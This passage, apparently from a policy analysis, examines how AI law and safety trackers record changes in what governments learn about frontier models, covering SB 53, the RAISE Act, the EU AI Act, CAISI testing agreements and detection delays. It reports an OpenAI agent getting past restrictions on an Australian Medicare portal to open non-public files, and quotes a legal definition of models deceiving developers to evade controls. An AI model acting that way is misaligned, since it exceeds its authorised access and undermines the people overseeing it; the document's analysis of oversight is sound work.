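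The IAPP also leaves out bills that apply only to government bodies and bills that create task forces or advisory councils. These exclusions suit a company's lawyers, but they omit much of what determines a government's ability to analyse information. For example, the tracker would not include a bill that abolished the office that receives incident reports but left companies' duties unchanged.

The OECD's entries come from official contacts in each country and from its own experts. Users can see who last changed an entry, and when, but not when anyone last checked it. The person responsible for updating an entry may work for a government that has weakened its own oversight, and would then have little reason to describe the change as a cut. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* announces plans to let national contacts contribute directly and to show new initiatives in real time. This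 would shorten the delay in detecting policies that governments want to advertise, but might do little for the others.

The AI Index counts a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Stanford HAI warns that this filter probably captures only part of state policy. For example, a budget act that cut an oversight office's funding without using the phrase would not count. The United States leads the index's ranking of G20 countries by national AI laws, with 25 between 2016 and 2025, and South Korea follows with 17. The ranking has no entry for the European Union, so readers who used it to find the strictest regulators would miss the EU's AI Act.

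### Laws that reduce oversight also count

Even simple totals differ between sources. Stanford HAI counts 150 state AI laws enacted in 2025, while *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number at roughly 100. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists more than 200 state AI laws in total, and the IAPP, which uses narrower criteria, counts eight. Each figure may be correct under its own definition of an AI law.

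The bigger problem is that a count has no direction. Stanford HAI records 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016, and many readers would take this as a sign of growing control. Three of the examples in the chapter show otherwise:

- "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" is an executive order that replaced the Biden administration's order on AI safety. It told agencies to suspend or rescind actions under the old order that conflicted with the new policy.
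- "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" is an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" updated export controls on advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, so by the end of the year it no longer applied.

The state figures have the same weakness. In April 2025, Montana enacted a "right to compute" law that lets the government restrict people's use of computing resources, including AI tools, only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It also requires companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The law therefore adds a duty while making future restrictions harder, and a count of laws can't show which effect is larger.

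Texas removed most of an AI bill's private-sector obligations before enacting it, but trackers would have counted it as one law in either form. Nationally, the number of bills rose while their scope narrowed. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026), the startup advocacy group Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in the 2026 session, but finds that frameworks covering many sectors lost ground to rules on specific products.

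Stanford HAI cautions that volume "is also not a measure of significance". Its chapter also includes one measure of what lawmakers hear, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. This rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and was 102 in 2025. Over the last five Congresses, industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% to 37%, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%. These figures show who spoke to Congress, but not whether lawmakers obtained information companies would have preferred to keep private.

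### How the trackers record a delay or a repeal

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. In 2025, after failing to agree on amendments, its legislature delayed key compliance dates to mid-2026. The web version of the IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) is marked as last updated on 6 October 2025 and gives the law's effective date as 1 February 2026. Anyone relying on that copy in spring 2026 would have thought companies already had to comply.

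The March 2026 edition avoids the error by giving no effective dates. Its six stages run from "introduced" to "signed", so Colorado's law had the same status before and after the delay. No stage covers a law that a legislature has postponed or repealed, or that a court has blocked. The IAPP can work around this by adding notes, like the one in New York's entry that the law is "to be amended per agreement with Governor".

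President Trump's repeal of the Biden order in January 2025 matters more for frontier AI, because that order included reporting requirements for advanced models. The repeal is outside the scope of the two state trackers. The AI Index explains the change well in its text but lists the Trump administration's replacement order among the year's new regulations.

Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), from another law firm, includes only legislation introduced in the current session, so an older law could lose its funding or expire without appearing there. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, tags each document by the governance strategies it uses, which comes closer to recording what a law does. But AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that a second editor has yet to check the summary and tags.

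### Federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption could remove a state's access to information even if the state's law stayed the same. In July 2025 the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. In December the president issued the executive order on a national framework, and in March 2026 the White House published the policies it wanted Congress to enact. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) counts two failed attempts at pre-emption legislation by then. The effort was still under way in July, when Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had nonetheless enacted more than 100 new AI laws.

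The December order directs the Justice Department to sue, asks the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers too burdensome, and ties some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws, but it doesn't itself cancel any state's reporting duty. The order leaves states free to regulate child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own purchases of AI. It makes no such exception for laws that require frontier developers to report incidents, and Hayden names the RAISE Act as an example of the state laws the administration objects to.

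If Congress passed a pre-emption law, the AI Index would add one to the US total. Its count of state laws enacted in 2025 would remain 150, because it records laws passed, not laws still in force. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so California's legislature would not need to repeal it, and the IAPP's tracker could still list it as "signed".

SB 53 is a small example of pre-emption. It overrides any rule that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A tracker that counts SB 53 as one new law would not show that local governments had lost a power.

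### What California receives

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts extra duties on "large" ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Sorting its provisions by recipient gives a very different picture from the IAPP's three marks:

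| Information | Recipient | Deadline | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's safety framework | Everyone | Review at least yearly; changes within 30 days, with reasons | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | Everyone | By the time of release | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | No |
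| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No, only anonymised and aggregated information |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovering the risk | The act sets no specific rule |
| Safety employee's warning about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act | Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company | None | No, only anonymised and aggregated information |

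The state gets the same versions of the framework and the transparency report as the public. A developer can redact both documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act doesn't require it to send that text to the state.

The confidential material could be more valuable, especially the summaries on in-house use. But these summaries cover the developer's own assessments, and the act gives no official the right to test the model. It also does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand more documents or order a developer to change its practices. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file or violates its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the act's penalty applies only to large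 ones.

The definition of an incident further limits what developers must report. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act sets that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model escapes without causing such harm, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk by the way it did so. This wording helps explain why the break-in at Hugging Face triggered no mandatory report.

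### How California could lose access under the same law

SB 53 contains several provisions that could reduce what the state receives without any amendment.

The most important one lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's rules on reporting incidents. The federal standard has to be at least substantially equivalent, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that declared it would follow the federal standard could then stop sending incident reports to the state. Breaking the federal standard would still violate California's act, though the state might find violations harder to notice. The developer would still have to send summaries on in-house use, because they come under a different section.

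This provision spares companies from filing the same report twice, and it could work well if federal officials shared the reports they received. A tracker would need to cover the office's regulations to record the change, because the statute itself would not change.

The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a confidential testing agreement counts as such a contract and forbids the developer to share the test results, California might not receive some information. A lawyer might dispute either condition, and outsiders might never see the agreement.

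A developer can also replace the three-month interval between summaries with another "reasonable" one by informing the office in writing. A change to six months would halve the number of summaries, and the act doesn't require anyone to announce it.

To keep SB 53's definitions from becoming outdated, California's Department of Technology must review each year from 2027 whether they still cover developers at the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations until the legislature acts. A tracker could usefully record both the recommendations and the legislature's response.

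### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that it would create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

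The RAISE Act's duties begin long after it was signed. Between them, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) report that developers have to register from November 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The IAPP's March edition lists the act among signed laws, beside SB 53 and with the same number of marks, so a reader could not tell from it that California had begun to receive reports and New York had not.

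The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 because it lets a public authority ask for more than a company chooses to send. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it, and their access can include the source code. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

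The European Commission's powers to enforce the duties on providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, so a tracker with one effective date per law would have to choose between the two. Developers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports and commits signatories to sending the office a report on each covered model. Most of this material stays confidential.

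The EU has also postponed part of the act. In the spring of 2026, Orrick reported a political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the package's entry into force to 27 July. The package postpones the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

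The delay is a loss for the people these systems assess and for the authorities that supervise their use. But it doesn't postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, which have applied since August 2025. A tracker entry that read "AI Act delayed" would therefore wrongly suggest that oversight of frontier models had been postponed. The 2026 AI Index came out in April, too early to include the Omnibus. If the next edition also comes out in April, it will cover the change about nine months after it took effect.

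### Whether anyone files or reads the reports

A complete list of legal duties would still not show whether companies had complied. Stanford HAI says its data on national AI strategies should be viewed as "policy intent rather than actual progress", and the same caution applies to reporting laws. Statute trackers also omit voluntary testing agreements such as CAISI's.

Some of the missing facts are hard to get in California because the legislature exempted incident reports, summaries on in-house use and employees' warnings from the state's Public Records Act. It did so because their contents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed.

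If that report shows no incidents, it could mean that none occurred or that developers failed to discover or report them. The act requires no equivalent report on the summaries. A large developer could miss two quarterly filings, and the public would probably find out only if the Attorney General sued or somebody leaked it.

The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but it doesn't require anyone to review the summaries on in-house use. It tells the office to restrict access to staff who need to know, but doesn't specify their number or expertise, or set a budget for this work. The act's section on a public computing cluster shows how much funding matters, since it takes effect only if the legislature provides the money.

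A tracker's maintainer could still collect some of this information without publishing anything sensitive. The act's exemption covers the reports but doesn't mention the office's staffing, its budget or the number of filings it has received. The maintainer could request those figures every quarter and record the date of each answer or refusal. But the state might argue that the number of filings would reveal too much, especially when only a few companies have to file.

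## What governments received in 2025 and 2026, and what the trackers recorded

Five events in 2025 and 2026 changed what a government could learn about advanced AI or showed what it could do with its powers. Comparing these events with the trackers' published entries shows whether a reader of the trackers would have learned of them. Britain's uncertain access to American models in autumn 2026 is a sixth case, though there is less evidence for it.

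A tracker can miss an event because none of its indicators covers it, which is a gap in design, or simply because its latest edition came out before the event. Stanford's latest transparency index dates from December 2025 and its AI Index from April 2026. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition on 3 June 2026. The institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, but SaferAI rates only company policies. The trackers could therefore reasonably have recorded the first two events below. The later ones should be judged by whether an existing indicator could cover them in a future edition.

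### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The Trump administration turned it into CAISI in 2025, and according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the new centre looked set to shift its focus from AI safety to AI acceleration.

NIST said in May 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. This role requires CAISI to serve the companies whose models it tests. NIST also expects the testing to inform officials about the state of international competition in AI.

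Yet the laboratory doesn't seem to have lost access to models in 2025. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued. It also published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. A tracker entry recording the conversion as a loss of government access would have been wrong, at least at first.

CAISI showed clearer signs of weakness in 2026. In April, its new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, left after four days, reportedly pushed out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

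In the autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Either group could be right, but a count of the models the centre can test would not reflect any of these changes.

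The company indices have no indicators for a laboratory's mandate, leadership or reporting line. The state trackers leave out federal bodies, and the AI Index counts laws and regulations, so it would not record a change of name. The OECD's navigator lists government initiatives, so the conversion would fit there. In the AI Safety Index, the change is visible in OpenAI's entry on external testing, which uses the name CAISI.

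### The agreements of 5 May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson told Axios were "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements cover five developers.

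The agreements let CAISI assess models before and after release. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI's findings can therefore reach officials who could act on them, which matters because CAISI itself can't order a company to do anything. NIST says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

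CAISI has not published the terms of the agreements, so it is hard to tell how much access they give. Outsiders don't know how long before a launch CAISI receives a model, or what happens if a company refuses a request. The total of more than 40 evaluations has no breakdown by year or developer, so outsiders can't tell from it whether testing is growing.

A second voluntary arrangement is just as opaque. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

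Outsiders can calculate coverage. Four of the nine companies in the summer AI Safety Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI), or 44%, had an agreement with CAISI. Microsoft isn't in the index. Meta was the only American-owned company in the index without an agreement, and the other four without one were Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai.

The 44% understates what CAISI can test, because CAISI needs no agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download, such as those DeepSeek and Mistral publish. It does need an agreement to see a model before release. The 44% also overstates what CAISI is sure to see, because an agreement doesn't guarantee that it will test every new model from the company that signed.

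The Future of Life Institute continued collecting evidence for 29 days after the announcement, but its entries on external testing for Google DeepMind and xAI list no government laboratory. The omission may be correct, because each entry covers one particular model. An agreement to test future models would appear only after the institute assessed one of those models, and only if the company or CAISI had disclosed the test.

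The index also has five indicators on voluntary cooperation. They cover the G7's reporting process, the EU code of practice, the Seoul summit commitments, the institute's own survey and its statement on superintelligence. None covers a signed agreement with a government laboratory, though it would fit well in this group.

The next edition of Stanford's transparency index could record the agreements under two indicators, one on commitments to government bodies and one on coordinating evaluation with them. SaferAI would record them only if the companies wrote them into their safety frameworks. The legislative trackers had nothing to record because no legislature had acted.

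### Britain's access in autumn 2026

UK AISI also depends on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. In September, the press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold models at the White House's request. UK AISI described a narrower restriction in a letter published that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

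In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. His statement is good evidence about Google, but it doesn't show that British testers had regained whatever OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies in the September reports, had withheld.

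Narayan also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A foreign government could end this access even if Britain repealed no law and cut no budget.

An index that comes out twice a year could easily miss such a gap. If a laboratory loses access in September and regains it in October, the editions before and after may look the same. The AI Safety Index would record the interruption only if the model it assessed came out during the gap and the company or UK AISI disclosed that British testers hadn't seen it before its release.

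### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

The US government's most forceful action of the period came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Export-control law restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. It could presumably be applied to a chatbot because a public release reaches users abroad. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

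The restrictions don't seem to have lasted long. White, a staff writer at the IAPP, covered a European Parliament hearing on 14 July at which members questioned Anthropic about American control over access to frontier models. The US had recently decided to drop restrictions. If these were the ones on Fable 5, the suspension lasted six weeks at most.

The order shows that the federal government could act without an AI statute. Congress had passed no law for stopping a model from going on sale, so a reader of the legislative trackers would have wrongly concluded that the government had no legal means of doing so. Company indices can't correct this error, because they score developers' practices.

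The order is weaker evidence of how well informed the department was. Anthropic already had an agreement that allowed CAISI to test its models before release. If CAISI had tested Fable 5 and found a serious danger, the government could have raised it before launch. The order came a few days after launch, which suggests that officials learned something new after the release or that earlier test results reached the decision-makers late. It is also possible that the testers and the department disagreed about the risk.

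The European hearing also suggests that when one government uses its power over a model, it can reduce what other governments get to see. A single score for "government oversight" would have to count the Fable 5 order as a gain for the US government and perhaps a loss for the EU.

The AI Safety Index mentions the directive only in its introduction. Its reviewers received the evidence on 3 June, almost certainly before the directive was issued. The next edition could include it under "Major Safety Incidents & Response", but that indicator covers harm from a company's products and the company's response, so it would be an odd place to credit a government with using its powers. The AI Index might count a general rule on exporting models as a federal regulation, but a directive to one company may not qualify.

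### 84 days to notify Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The files held aggregate data, and the government said that the agent had not reached personal information. The case is especially useful for studying oversight because officials have given dates for most of its stages, so anyone can measure how long the government had to wait.

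| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| August | OpenAI reportedly learns of it | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for cybersecurity | 89 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 96 |
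| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 98 |

Reports disagree on when the access began. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated it to 18 June, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) also puts it in June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which would cut the delay to 54 days. June has more support, and only June fits EconoTimes' description of the access as nearly three months old when OpenAI reported it.

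For the first six to ten weeks of the 84 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so no reporting rule could have made it disclose it. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Legal deadlines usually start from discovery (California allows 15 days), so OpenAI could have met or missed such a deadline. Anyone running a tracker would need the exact date of discovery to determine which, and OpenAI is best placed to supply it.

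OpenAI sent the notice to a generic address at Services Australia, which took five days to alert the Signals Directorate, according to Dnews' *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα*. OpenAI described the vulnerability that its agent had found, but the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September. On that view, Australia received the information after 84 days but didn't understand it until 12 days later.

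The government is partly at fault. Its own systems had not detected the breach, and the official inquiry will examine why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that show further delays in Canberra. An index that scored only companies would not capture these government failures.

OpenAI was quicker to notify the European Commission that summer. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about recent security incidents before making them public. The incidents were different, so the comparison is loose. But the Commission already had regular contact with both companies and a law that requires developers to report serious incidents, whereas Australia received an email to a general inbox.

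The breach happened 15 days after the evidence cut-off for the summer AI Safety Index, and OpenAI disclosed it after the index was published. But the index included OpenAI's answer that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. This is one of the few cases in which an indicator showed a weakness before an event exposed it. It is only one case, though, and a written policy might not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of the breach.

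OpenAI's mark on notification could rise in the next edition, even though that edition covers the company's 84-day delay. In mid-September OpenAI announced a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight, and reviewers could reasonably give it credit for this. To avoid a confusing result, the institute would need to score the policy and the record separately. The Australian dates show that it could score the record by counting the days of delay.

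American agencies have since asked developers to report such events. On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The practices cover any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, including implicit ones, even if nobody is killed or injured. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should share details of these incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the National Security Agency.

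This definition would probably have covered the Medicare breach. But the practices are voluntary, and the two agencies they name are American, so following the practices would not necessarily have got the news to the Australian government any sooner. No legislative tracker of the kind described above would list the practices, since they are neither a bill nor a law.

### The European Commission's first requests

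The European Commission received information from AI developers before it had the power to demand it. The Commission says its AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025, and that these remain its first choice for checking compliance. Companies decided whether to give it access to their models. In May 2026, the American broadcaster KFGO quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

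The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right, because the press was already covering the requests on 26 August.

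There were two sets of questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first set went to developers that included some of the most advanced, and asked about:

- how they protect their models against theft, whether by people or by an AI system
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
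- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The second set asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Many later accounts don't separate the two sets. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman's combined total of more than 30 companies for safety, security and training data. A tracker entry of "30 developers questioned about safety" would probably overstate the number.

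Companies are legally obliged to answer the requests, which were titled "Simple request for information". A company that ignores the first request risks a fine for not answering only after the Commission sends another. Still, companies no longer decide which topics to discuss, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the company's answer is inadequate.

The number of requests would be a poor measure of this new power. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some providers hadn't received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. A company that received no request might therefore be one the Commission knows well. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests.

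The answers are a better sign of access. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was reviewing them by 11 October and could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. It had also added 38 people to the AI Office. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups argue that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations.

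That criticism is fair. Officials learn more from a written answer about security than from a public policy, but they still have to trust that the company's answer is true. It would be a bigger step for the Commission to test the models itself than to send the August requests.

The requests came too late for the latest editions of the indices, and none of the indicators would count them. The AI Safety Index scores whether a company has signed the EU code, not whether it answers the Commission's questions. Two of the organisations behind the trackers reported the events elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute publishes Uuk's newsletter, and the IAPP published Mätzler's article on 2 December. Both organisations evidently had the information, but their trackers have no field for it.

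### Which events left a trace

None of these events demonstrably changed a company's published score, partly because of timing and partly because the scores rate companies' conduct. In most of these cases a government took the decisive step, by changing a laboratory's mandate, suspending a model or sending questions, and a company's conduct can stay the same when that happens. The Medicare breach is the exception, because how long the government waited depended largely on what OpenAI noticed and when it chose to write.

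| Date | What the authority gained or lost | Source | What the trackers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The US testing laboratory got a new name and mandate, and its access continued | Axios | No indicator covers it. CAISI's name appears in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI gained agreements to test unreleased models from three more developers | NIST | Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing": CAISI in OpenAI's entry, no state laboratory for Google DeepMind or xAI |
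| June 2026 | The US Commerce Department used export-control law to suspend Fable 5 | Future of Life Institute | Summer 2026 AI Safety Index: in the introduction, under no indicator |
| 18 June to 10 September 2026 | Australia waited 84 days for notice of a breach | EconoTimes | Too late for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications" could cover it |
| 24 August 2026 | The European Commission made its first formal demands for information | Mätzler | Too late for the latest editions, and no indicator covers it |
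| September and October 2026 | UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 and was later testing Gemini 4 Argon | The Indian Express | Too late for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing" could cover it |

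## How the trackers compare in evidence, timing and agreement

A tracker can report a change in government access only if one of its indicators covers the change, and the report is useful only if it arrives in time. The table compares the main trackers on coverage and timing. In the last column, the strict count includes indicators that name a public authority as a recipient of information or a partner in testing. The generous count adds indicators that cover governments among other things, such as Stanford's indicator on specialized access.

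| Tracker | Subject | Evidence | Verification | Last update | Typical interval | Indicators about government access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies publish | Company reports and public documents | Two scorers; companies review drafts | December 2025 | 7 months, then 19 | 1 of 100 (generous count: 3) |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' safety practices | Public documents, news and a survey | Published files; no check of company claims | July 2026 | 5 to 7 months | 1 of 37 (generous count: 2) |
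| SaferAI | Text of safety frameworks | The frameworks | Published quotations and reasoning | July 2026 | Irregular | 2 of 65 |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' actions against catastrophe | Public information | One scorer; corrections from readers | September 2025 | None; upkeep has ended | 0 of 7 categories |
| IAPP | State bills on private companies | Bills and laws | Readers can check the official texts | March 2026 | Irregular | 1 of 12 kinds of duty |
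| OECD | Government policies | Entries by officials and OECD experts | Shows who last changed an entry | Differs by entry | Whenever someone edits | No scored indicators |
| AI Index | Enacted laws and federal rules | Official texts | Readers can repeat the keyword search | April 2026 | One year | No scored indicators |

The dates for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch come from the Future of Life Institute. NCSL's yearly lists would add little to the table, because they sort bills by subject without scoring them.

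The IAPP tracker devotes the largest share to government access, at 8%, but the column counted also covers duties to consumers. Even on the generous count, the company indices devote at most 5% of their indicators to government access. No tracker includes confirmation from authorities of what information they received. Governments supply entries to the OECD, but those entries describe the governments' own policies.

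### How long a change takes to appear

Suppose an index comes out every T days, and its makers publish it d days after their evidence cut-off. If an event is equally likely on any day between two cut-offs, it waits T/2 days on average for the next cut-off. Readers then wait another d days for publication:

average detection delay = T/2 + d

An event just before the cut-off appears after d days, and one just after it appears after about T + d.

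The AI Safety Index nominally comes out every six months, so the interval between editions, T, is about 182 days. The institute closed its evidence on 3 June 2026 and Axios covered the results on 7 July, so the lag from evidence to publication, d, is 34 days. The average delay, T/2 + d, is therefore 91 + 34 = 125 days. The last interval was longer, because Cumming announced the winter edition on 2 December 2025, 217 days before the summer one. Using that interval raises the average delay to about 143 days.

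The calculation is less straightforward for Stanford's transparency index, because its editions are unevenly spaced and it has no single evidence cut-off. The editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, so the gaps were about seven and 19 months, with a mean of 13 months, or 396 days. According to the timeline in Wan and colleagues, companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June 2025, and companies replied to their draft scores in August and September. Stanford HAI announced the results on 9 December. This makes d 162 days if the cut-off is the end of June, or 70 days if it is the end of September.

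| Index and interval | T (days) | d (days) | Average delay (days) | Longest delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, nominal schedule | 182 | 34 | 125 | 216 |
| AI Safety Index, latest gap | 217 | 34 | 143 | 251 |
| Transparency index, mean gap | 396 | 70 to 162 | 268 to 360 | 466 to 558 |
| Transparency index, latest gap | 578 | 70 to 162 | 359 to 451 | 648 to 740 |

These figures use the gaps between publication dates to approximate the gaps between cut-offs. The third row also understates the delay, because more events happen during a long gap than a short one. About 73% of events (19/26) would fall in the 19-month gap and wait 9.5 months on average, while the rest would wait 3.5 months. The average wait is then 7.9 months instead of 6.5, and the average delay is 310 to 402 days.

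The two possible cut-offs for the transparency index probably also apply differently to new disclosures and withdrawals. A company that published something new in August 2025 could tell the scorers when it replied to its draft, but one that withdrew something that month had no reason to mention it. New disclosures could therefore count until September, while withdrawals after June could easily go unnoticed until the next edition.

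The press can report results long after the research was done. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported the transparency index's December 2025 scores on 13 October 2026, more than 15 months after the researchers finished compiling the reports. Tracker makers can also fall behind on each other's work. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 list of related projects includes the index's 2023 and 2024 editions but not the December 2025 edition.

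The formula doesn't apply to trackers whose maintainers update an entry whenever something happens. Their delay is the time a maintainer takes to hear of an event and edit the entry. This could be a few days for a signed bill, but a maintainer might never record that a testing agreement has lapsed if nobody announces it, since nothing would prompt them to check. The makers of a periodic index are more likely to notice such a lapse because they return to the same questions for every edition.

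These delays apply only to events that an indicator covers and for which the evidence is public. The AI Safety Index has no indicator for CAISI's agreements of May 2026, so it would not have recorded them even on a faster schedule.

### How far two indices agree

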